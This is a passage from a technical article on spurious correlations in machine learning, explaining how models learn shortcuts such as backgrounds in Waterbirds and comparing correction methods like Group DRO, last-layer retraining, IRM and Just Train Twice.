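# Spurious correlations and how to correct them in images, text, graphs and reinforcement learning

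## Spurious correlations and how the four kinds of data differ

In statistics, a spurious correlation is an association between two quantities, neither of which causes the other. It arises by coincidence or because a third factor affects both, as when ice-cream sales and drownings rise together in hot weather. Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely. A model learns a spurious correlation when it predicts from something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but may not accompany it elsewhere. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a classifier can learn to tell the animals apart by the colour of the ground. It will then label a cow on sand as a camel. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) describes a network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Technicians at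 three American hospitals had placed a small metal token in the corner of each X-ray, in a slightly different position at each hospital, and the network had learned to use the token.

The token and the sand are spurious features, which are properties of the input that correlate with the label (the answer the model should give) in the training data but do not determine it. A core feature, such as the shape of the animal or the state of the lung, is a property whose relation to the label holds wherever people will use the model. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. ERM does not distinguish between core and spurious features, so the model can rely on any feature that lowers the average loss.

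### Groups, environments and two kinds of loss

The damage shows only when one splits the average. A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Suppose there are m groups, with shares p₁ to pₘ of the training data, and the model's mean loss within them is L₁ to Lₘ. Then:

average loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₘLₘ

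worst-group loss = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

A group that makes up 1% of the data can have a very high loss and barely change the average. The worst-group loss is the loss on the group where the model does worst, however small that group is. Worst-group accuracy is likewise the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. Its most obvious limitation is that someone must first identify the right groups.

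An environment is a source or setting of data, and how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label differs between environments. Using environments requires less prior knowledge, since three hospitals can supply three environments even if nobody has noticed the token.

### The Waterbirds example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image collection in which they controlled the spurious feature themselves. They took photographs of birds, cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a new scene, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and everything else as a landbird. In the training set they gave 95% of each class the matching background and 5% the other one. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting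 counts:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "landbird" for land backgrounds and "waterbird" for water backgrounds is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. Its 240 errors are all the landbirds on water and all the waterbirds on land, so its accuracy on those two groups is 0%. In the test set, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the rule would score 50% there, no better than random guessing.

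Real networks end up somewhere between this rule and a proper bird classifier. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, until it fitted the training set. It scored 100% in every group of training images, but on test images its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. (They weighted the average by the groups' shares in the training set, so the two rare groups count for little.) Training accuracy therefore could not reveal the fault. The network had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land without learning enough from them to recognise new ones. A version trained for a single pass through the data had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% in the worst group, so it behaved almost like the background rule.

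### Why training favours the spurious feature

Spurious correlations come partly from how people collect data. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), lists selection bias as a frequent origin, along with unequal group sizes and sampling noise, the chance patterns in a limited sample. MultiNLI is a text dataset of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to create contradictions by adding "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". Of the 206,175 training pairs that Sagawa and colleagues used, only 1,521 combine a negation word with a sentence that follows from its partner. Treating negation as a sign of contradiction therefore raises a model's average loss only slightly.

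Selection explains why the shortcut is available, but not why a network takes it when a better feature is there too. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied that question with artificial data. It measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. In one dataset, each image stacks a handwritten digit on a photograph. Zero always comes with a car and one with a truck, so either half gives the label perfectly. After training, swapping in random photographs hardly changed the network's outputs, while swapping in random digits reduced its performance to chance.

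In the synthetic data, the networks relied on the simple feature alone, even though it could give at most 95% correct answers and each complex feature could give 100%. This tendency to fit simple patterns first, and sometimes only those, is called simplicity bias.

Later work qualifies this picture. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined networks trained on the digit-and-photograph images and found that their leading components do respond to the photograph. A network can apparently represent a feature without using it in its final answers. A feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can pick it up, also matters alongside its simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied availability and predictiveness separately and found that models sometimes favoured the more available feature over the more predictive one.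 The size, colour and spatial frequency of an image background all changed how readily models used it.

The training algorithm also affects how much a model relies on a spurious feature. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the classic algorithm, learns features one at a time, strongest first, while the newer Muon learns all features at about the same speed. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared the two on handwritten digits, adding to each image a single lit pixel whose position gave away the label. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature, and SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did. When the pixel was bright, it was the stronger feature, and Muon did better. So simplicity bias hurts when the spurious feature is dominant and can help when it isn't.

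How much data there is also changes the outcome. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. With N examples, a rule costs

total cost = C + N × D

where C is the number of bits needed to write down the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cause. A background rule has low C and high D. A rule based on the bird's anatomy has higher C and lower D, and it becomes the cheaper of the two once N exceeds the difference in C divided by the difference in D. More data therefore favours the core feature, up to a point. If the inputs also contain intricate clues to which environment they came from, a still larger N makes it worthwhile to learn those clues, and they fail in a new environment. Marty and colleagues tested this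 on coloured digits with hidden watermarks, and the networks moved between features in the sequence the theory predicts.

### A proof for the XOR problem

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) traces what happens inside a network throughout training in one small case. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they agree. Neither number alone carries information about the label, so a learner has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a minority of examples, whose share is λ. The other numbers are noise. SGD trains a two-layer network on fresh batches of examples.

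Early in training, the weight on the spurious number grows exponentially. The XOR component also grows roughly exponentially, but the signal that starts its growth is weaker by a factor of about √d, so it falls far behind. Soon the network's answer is just the sign of the spurious number.

The spurious weight then suppresses the learning of XOR, because examples that the network already classifies correctly and with confidence contribute almost nothing to the gradient, which determines how the weights change. Nearly all examples belong to the majority and are already classified this way, so the network can learn less about XOR from the data as the spurious weight grows. As d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens at a sample size that, up to slowly growing factors, would have been enough to learn XOR if the third number had carried no information.

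The proof requires an extreme correlation, with λ shrinking towards zero faster than 1/log d. If λ stays constant, the misclassified minority examples keep opposing the growth of the spurious weight, which eventually overshoots and declines. In simulations with d = 100, XOR learning stayed suppressed at λ = 0.1, but for larger values some neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. Even then, the network kept the spurious feature in a separate set of neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified single neuron, in which the XOR component grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.28 for a minority share of 5% and 0.09 for 1%, so the neuron learns XOR more slowly when the correlation is stronger. The theorem does not cover Waterbirds, which has a fixed 5% minority and a far larger network, but the mechanism it describes is consistent with the 6.7% worst-group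 accuracy after one pass.

### What "spurious" can mean

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but few machine-learning researchers use the word that way. Bell and Wang went through 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to generalise to new data. Papers also described such correlations as irrelevant to the task (104 papers), harmful (80) or unlike anything a human would use (53), and some gave several reasons. In May 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* noted that the field still has no unified formal definition.

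In practice, "spurious" can mean non-causal, unstable or unwanted, and a correlation can be one of these without being the others. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon governs both, and changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation between them is non-causal. It is also very stable, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night would do fairly well. A correlation can also be stable but unwanted. CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has just 1,387 blond men among its 162,770 training images. A classifier that guessed hair colour from sex would be objectionable even if that proportion held everywhere.

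Instability has the clearest formal definition. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a feature as stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every environment, and unstable if it varies. Unstable features can still carry information. In the paper's example of coloured digits, shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is more accurate in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. Someone who knew how colour related to the label in a new environment would predict better with both features than with shape alone.

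In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used every available feature with models restricted to features that cause the outcome. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data from health, employment, education and politics. The models with every feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both on familiar populations and on new ones. Adding features that the outcome itself causes, such as high blood pressure in the prediction of diabetes, improved accuracy on new populations. Nastl and Hardt consider these results compatible with the theory behind causal prediction, which says that causal predictors have the best worst-case performance when shifts can be arbitrarily large. The shifts in their data were probably milder than that, and they could only approximate the true list of causes.

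For someone repairing a model, the fact that a feature is not a cause is therefore a poor reason to remove it. A better reason is that its correlation with the target is unstable, because data from a second environment can reveal this. But stability depends on which environments are compared. As Bell and Wang point out, no correlation holds under every conceivable distribution, and researchers seldom specify which distributions they mean.

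### Images, text, graphs and acting agents

Sagawa and colleagues could build Waterbirds because they could cut each bird out of its photo along its outline and paste it onto another background. Spurious features are harder to separate in the other three kinds of data. In text, a negation word is easy to delete, but deleting it may reverse the meaning of the sentence. In a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, the spurious part may be a cluster of atoms in a molecule or a user's connections in a social network, and removing it can change what the label describes. In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes, and its earlier actions help determine what it observes next. However, the agent may be able to change something and see whether the outcome changes too, which is impossible with a static dataset.

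| Data type | One example | Can one cut out or edit the spurious part? | Are examples independent? | Can the learner intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | A picture with its label | Often, if it is a background or an object; less easily if it is texture or lighting | Mostly, except for pictures from the same camera, patient or site | No |
| Text | A sentence, pair or document with its label | Words are easy to swap, but a swap may alter the meaning and the label | Mostly, except for texts by the same writer | No, with a fixed dataset |
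| Graphs | A node with its neighbours, or a whole graph | Links and nodes are easy to delete, but the result may have another label or be impossible, as with a molecule | Separate graphs mostly; nodes within one graph no | No, with a fixed dataset |
| Acting agents | One moment of an episode: observation, action and sometimes reward | In a simulator, often; in recordings, with difficulty, since traces of past actions run through them | No: each observation depends on earlier ones and on the actions taken | Yes, if it can act during training; no, if it learns only from recordings |

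## General methods to try first

Some correction methods work on any kind of input because they change how much each training example counts, add a penalty to the loss or refit the network's last layer. They differ mainly in what the user has to know about the training data. Some need the group of every example, which for Waterbirds means recording the background as well as the bird. Others need only the environment each example came from, and a few need neither.

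### Reweighting and subsampling

A user who has group labels can make every group count equally. With n examples in four groups, each example gets the weight

weight = n / (4 × size of its group)

For the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, the weights are 0.34 for a landbird on land, 1.13 for a waterbird on water, 6.5 for a landbird on water and 21.4 for a waterbird on land. Each group's weights add up to about 1,199. The background rule is right on 95% of the original images but only half of the weighted data, so it is no longer an easy way to lower the loss. Drawing training examples from the four groups with equal probability, instead of multiplying the losses, has the same effect on average.

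Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the data, but the method still works. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each. On Waterbirds, subsampling reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy and reweighting 87.6%.

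Both methods assume that the user has named the right spurious feature. Reweighting also assumes that the network cannot fit every training example perfectly, because once the loss on an example is almost zero, multiplying it by 21 changes almost nothing. For logistic regression, this argument can be made exact. If a straight boundary can separate the classes and the model is trained without regularization, the boundary converges to the one with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have. Subsampling can move that boundary because it removes examples.

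Reweighting therefore needs regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Two common forms are early stopping and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 12 points for reweighting and 1.5 points for subsampling. Network size matters for the same reason. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger networks increased worst-group error with reweighting but reduced it with subsampling. On CelebA, a large network with subsampling had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for a small network with reweighting, although their average errors were nearly equal.

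Subsampling fails when it discards examples the network needs to learn the task. The smallest of the six groups in MultiNLI has 1,521 sentence pairs, so cutting every group to that size keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Training on this subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, barely above the 67.6% from standard training.

### Group DRO

Fixed weights amount to a guess about which groups will be hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, adjusts the weights during training. It minimises the worst-group loss directly. An earlier algorithm trained at each step on whichever group had the highest loss, and this proved unstable. Sagawa and colleagues' version keeps a weight q for every group, with all the weights adding up to 1. Each step draws an example from some group g, computes its loss ℓ and makes two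 updates:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η_q × ℓ), after which all the weights are divided by their sum

θ ← θ − η_θ × q_g × ∇ℓ

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, the two η are step sizes, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, η_q is 0.1, and one group has a loss of 2 while the others have a loss of 0.1. After one update per group, the hard group's weight is 0.29. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 0.69 after ten updates per group. In practice, the hard group's loss falls as the network improves on it, so the weights shift more slowly.

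If the loss is a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as Group DRO, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a small non-convex case in which no fixed weights lead to the Group DRO solution. On MultiNLI, drawing equally from all groups gave 64.8% worst-group accuracy, slightly below standard training at 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

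Idrissi and colleagues suggest a reason. Negation words appear in only 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs, so the network has to learn other features anyway. With such a mild correlation, the loss of usable data from fully balancing the groups cancels the benefit. Group DRO can make a milder correction. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the poor result of subsampling on the same data.

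Group DRO shares the main weakness of reweighting. Once a network fits every training example, even the worst group's training loss is almost zero, so there is almost nothing left to minimise. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to that point on CelebA, Group DRO and standard training both had 41.1% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO reached 88.3% with early stopping, or 86.7% with weight decay a thousand times stronger than usual.

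Models overfit small groups more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the user tunes. On Waterbirds, the added term is about eight times larger for the smallest group than for the largest. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

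### Retraining only the last layer

A network can represent the core feature without relying on it. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), is based on this observation. DFR first trains the network as usual on all the data. It then replaces the last layer, which combines the learned features into an answer, and keeps the rest of the network frozen. DFR trains the new layer with logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group, using a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the regression on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results.

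The method needs group labels only for the held-out set, and the only setting to tune is the penalty strength. It assumes that standard training has already produced usable core features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds whose training set had no birds on the wrong background. The network had 38.4% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

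These networks had started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, which probably helped. But the result also held for most networks trained from scratch on images that stack a digit on top of a harder picture. The exception was when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the harder picture showed a car or a truck. The new last layer then could not recover the core feature well, although it could when the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images. Retraining the last layer is therefore most likely to fail when the spurious feature always predicts the label in the training data and the core feature is much more complex.

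Refitting only the last layer, as DFR does, also changes a model less than retraining all of it. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture, while people rely on shape. On images whose texture and shape conflict, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. DFR raised this to 34.0% using images with the texture removed, whereas training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

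Because the last layer has so much influence, retraining it can also undo a correction. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) started with a CelebA network that had reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy with Group DRO. They froze its features and fitted a new last layer on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% from standard training. A separate classifier could still predict the person's sex, the spurious feature, from the frozen features with 92.5% accuracy. Group DRO had improved the classifier without removing the spurious feature from the network, so anyone who adapts such a network to new data should test it again.

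### Environment labels: IRM and V-REx

Often nobody knows what the spurious feature is, but the source of each example is on record. Invariant learning uses these environment labels to find features whose relation to the label stays the same everywhere. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with three quantities, where x₁ is a cause of y and x₂ is an effect of y:

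x₁ = noise with variance σ²

y = x₁ + noise with variance σ²

x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict y in two environments, one where the variance σ² is 10 and one where it is 20. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁ itself in both environments. The best prediction from x₂ alone is x₂ × σ²/(σ² + ½), which multiplies x₂ by 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. This small difference shows that the relation between x₂ and y is unstable. Someone who pooled the data would miss this difference and rely mostly on x₂, because it predicts y much more accurately in training.

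Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the input on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Searching for it exactly would mean solving a second optimisation problem inside each step of the first. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation, IRMv1, which minimises

the sum over environments e of: R_e(f) + λ × (derivative of R_e(w × f) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

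R_e(f) is the mean loss of the predictor f in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w is a dummy that multiplies every prediction. If the derivative is not zero, scaling all predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in that environment, so f is not the best predictor there. In the example, a multiplier for x₂ between 0.952 and 0.976 is too large for one environment and too small for the other, so the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero for f = x₁.

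*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, V-REx, on the variance of the losses:

R₁(f) + R₂(f) + … + Rₘ(f) + β × variance of (R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f))

A predictor that uses an unstable feature will usually do better in some environments than in others, and a large β penalises this heavily. In an experiment with coloured digits, raising β led the network to ignore colour and use shape. Its training loss rose because colour predicted the label better than shape in the training environments. Group DRO minimises the worst-case training loss, which was lowest at a smaller β, so on the same environments it would have kept more of the dependence on colour.

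Both penalties assume that the spurious correlation varies between the training environments. If its strength is the same in all of them, the penalties can't distinguish it from a stable correlation. V-REx also assumes that the environments are about equally noisy, which isn't true in Arjovsky and colleagues' example. There, the rule "predict x₁" has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the variance is 25. The spurious rule, "predict x₂", has an error of 1 in both, so the variance is zero. V-REx and Group DRO would both select the spurious rule. IRMv1's penalty is still positive for that rule, because shrinking its predictions a little would lower the loss in both environments.

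A different weakness of IRMv1 is that its penalty imposes few constraints. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) shows that, for the usual classification losses, a zero penalty requires only that the average of output times label equal the average of output times predicted probability in each environment. This gives one equation per environment, so a predictor with many spurious features available can satisfy the equations for a few environments and still use those features. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRMv1 comes with a guarantee when there are more environments than spurious features, but can fail badly when there are fewer, even with a penalty near zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that the analysis assumes exact average losses over each whole population, while a user has only finite samples. IRM can therefore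 be applied to data from three hospitals, but that may be too few environments to trust the result.

### Methods that need neither kind of label

Without any labels beyond the right answers, a user can still exploit the order in which networks learn. If a network learns the spurious feature first, the examples it gets wrong early in training are mostly those on which the spurious feature misleads. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove this for a simplified model of training, under the condition

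β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples that follow the spurious correlation. For an initial period, examples that follow the correlation then have an expected loss below log 2, which is the loss of a coin flip, and the exceptions have a loss above it. With α at 95%, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature has to be at least 11% stronger than the core feature. If the correlation is weaker, the spurious feature has to be stronger still. When the condition fails, early mistakes no longer single out the exceptions, and the methods below lose their footing.

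Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) is the simplest form of this idea. It trains a network normally for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the training examples that the network misclassifies. It then trains a final network on a dataset that repeats each of those examples several times (up to 100 in some hyperparameter searches) and includes every other example once. Choosing the number of passes and copies still requires a small validation set with group labels.

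On Waterbirds, the mistakes JTT collected included 87.5% of the training images of waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the mistakes, compared with 1.2% of the training set. When Liu and colleagues replaced every collected image with another from the same group, worst-group accuracy only fell from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the choice of individual images hardly mattered. Leaving out the waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation, lowered worst-group accuracy by six points. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so part of JTT's effect is to balance the classes.

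The number of passes is critical. A network that trains too long makes no mistakes on its training data, which leaves nothing to upweight. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well only between 40 and 60 passes. Mistakes can also come from wrong labels or inherently hard examples. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the mistakes, so most of the extra weight went to other examples and JTT's gain was correspondingly small.

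Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. One is a bias-only model, meant to predict from the spurious feature alone so that it can steer the other. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the right answer and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 32%, so the model concentrates on what it already finds easy. The main network then weights each example by

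weight = loss of the bias-only model / (loss of the bias-only model + loss of the main network)

Suppose the main network gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. The example's weight is 0.09 if the bias-only model gives that answer a probability of 0.95, and 0.85 if it gives 0.05. The scheme fails when the bias-only model also learns core features, because examples that would help the main network learn those features then get low weights. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the scheme reached 78.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, below JTT on both.

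Environment inference, which Liu and colleagues describe as similar in spirit to JTT, uses the errors of a standard network to guess group labels, then trains a second model to be invariant across the guessed groups, or environments. It assumes that the standard network relied on the spurious feature and that invariant learning works with the guessed environments. Fazla and Hashemi quote a worst-group accuracy of 77.2% for it on Waterbirds. A proof from work on graph networks shows that environments cannot always be inferred from data without further information.

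Data pruning uses standard training on a small, selected part of the dataset. The usual selection scores measure how hard an example is. By the theorem above, these scores can be misleading here, because an ordinary bird on the wrong background looks hard and an unusual bird on the right background looks easy. When Fazla and Hashemi kept the 10% of Waterbirds with the lowest values of EL2N, a common score based on early errors, worst-group accuracy was 39.9%. Keeping the highest values gave 88.1% on Waterbirds but only 28.5% on UrbanCars-B, another image collection with misleading backgrounds.

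Their own method gives each example two scores, one for the spurious feature and one for the core feature. Each score is the example's mean loss over training. The spurious score comes from a biased network, trained with extra weight on examples it already predicts well. The core score comes from a second network, whose output is added to the biased network's log-probabilities so that relearning what the biased network learned does little to reduce the loss. The method first takes examples with a high spurious score, where the background is misleading, and then uses the core score to choose the rest.

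Standard training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds, about 480 images, reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced training on all the images. Training on a random 10% with equal groups, which requires group labels, reached 92.7%. Selecting images by score therefore worked almost as well as using group labels. Fazla and Hashemi tested only image collections, so it is unclear whether this would also work for text.

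### Results on images and text

Researchers have tested most of these methods on the same four datasets, two of images (Waterbirds and CelebA) and two of text (MultiNLI and CivilComments). In CivilComments, a model has to classify online comments as toxic or not, and toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups such as women or Muslims. The table gives worst-group accuracies from 2021 and 2022. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues and the last from Kirichenko and colleagues.

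| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Tuning only | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning only | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Held-out set only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

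The gains usually come with some loss of average accuracy. On CelebA, Group DRO lowered it from 95.6% to 92.9%, and JTT lowered it to 88.0%. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Kirichenko and colleagues tested IRM or V-REx on these datasets.

The results of standard training depend heavily on how carefully it is tuned. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, it reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, while JTT reached 85.6% and 75.6%. Averaged over the four datasets, JTT beat standard training by less than one point, and reweighting the classes, which needs no group labels during training, beat JTT by two points. Much of JTT's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline. Methods that use group labels kept a larger advantage, with Group DRO averaging 80.5% and subsampling by group 78.8%, against 73.5% for standard training.

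*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest results without group labels among those from 2025 and 2026 considered here. Its method, CHORD, also starts from a network with standard training and refits the last layer. To find the examples that the spurious feature misleads, CHORD uses each of several other pretrained networks to split every class into typical examples and outliers, which lie closer to the average of another class than to that of their own. It then checks each split in the original network's features by suppressing the difference between the typical examples and the outliers. Outliers that move back to their proper class as a result get extra weight.

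CHORD's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA, 75.3% on MultiNLI and 80.5% on CivilComments. On the two image datasets this is only 0.2 points above the best figures in the table, so methods since 2022 have improved more by needing fewer labels than by becoming more accurate. Group DRO is still ahead on MultiNLI. The large gain on CivilComments is doubtful. Apart from standard training, every method in Li and colleagues' table scores either between 68% and 71% or between 79% and 81% on that dataset. Li and colleagues state that all methods share the same group definitions, but they took many of the figures from earlier publications, and differences in how those publications formed the groups could explain the gap.

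The other networks contribute to CHORD's accuracy. On CelebA, CHORD scored 84.3% with the original network's features alone, and 75.3% when Li and colleagues replaced the other networks' splits with random ones. Like DFR, CHORD assumes that standard training has produced usable core features, and it refits the last layer on the validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that validation sets in this field tend to contain many examples from the rare groups. A user whose data are all equally biased would not have that advantage.

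The ranking of the methods varies somewhat by dataset, but the differences do not divide neatly between images and text. In the table, standard training comes last and JTT third on all four datasets. DFR leads on Waterbirds and Group DRO on MultiNLI, while the two are within a point of each other on CelebA. On CivilComments, all three corrections are within a point. MultiNLI is the main exception, as Idrissi and colleagues also found. In their comparison of methods that use group labels, reweighting, subsampling and Group DRO performed alike on every dataset except MultiNLI, where Group DRO was more than eight points ahead.

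If their explanation is right, the choice of method depends on how much of the data contains the spurious feature. Every photograph has a background, whereas most sentence pairs contain no negation word. Two datasets of each kind are too few to separate this from other differences between images and text. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, because in their experiments it needed less tuning than Group DRO and trained about seven times faster. For a spurious feature that appears in only a small part of the data, the MultiNLI results favour Group DRO.

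## Correcting image models

The general methods treat a photograph like any other input, but a spurious feature in a photograph often occupies its own region, as the grass around a cow does. Someone correcting an image model can cut out, mask or repaint that region. This approach is harder to use with texture, which is on the object itself, and it fails when the spurious feature covers the whole image.

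### How spurious features enter images

Most photographs show objects in their usual surroundings, so the surroundings help to predict the label. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much they help by removing the objects from photographs of nine kinds of thing, such as dogs, fish and vehicles, and training networks on what remained. The networks then classified roughly 40 to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

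Texture can also predict the class, since fur or scales often identify an animal without its outline. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, and removing the background does not change this.

Hospitals and devices also leave traces in medical images. The pneumonia network that used metal tokens comes from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. The token is a fairly easy case because it is visible and stays in a corner. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital workflows and imbalances in the patient population as other sources of shortcuts.

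Images contain barely visible traces of the camera model, of settings such as aperture and exposure time, and of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) found that these traces correlate with what a picture shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

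To test whether such correlations make networks rely on the traces, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training set. They combined 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour to get 22 compression settings, and randomly assigned one to each class. Each image received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. As p rose, compression interfered more with the networks' answers, and at high values of p, accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell. The networks also became better at detecting resizing and the camera's manufacturer, although the experiment had manipulated only compression. They had apparently learned to use faint pixel-level signals in general.

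### Testing what a model relies on

Xiao and colleagues' test set, ImageNet-9, has 450 test images for each of its nine classes. An algorithm separates each object from its background, and the object then goes onto a new background from either the same class or a random class. The measure of reliance is

background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

Both accuracies in the background gap are measured on cut-and-pasted images, which contain visible artefacts that lower accuracy by themselves. Comparing accuracy on random backgrounds with accuracy on the original photographs would be misleading, because the originals don't have these artefacts.

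A ResNet-50 trained on these nine classes scored 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones, a gap of 14.3 points. The same architecture trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues checked whether finer classes or more data explained the difference and found no evidence for either. They also found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class.

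ImageNet-9 only distinguishes matching from random backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) varied the mismatch by degrees, pasting objects from 918 classes onto 1,137 backgrounds. It counted two classes as close if their weights in the last layers of ten trained classifiers pointed in similar directions. All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance between object and background grew, losing about 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the farthest. The models included CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions.

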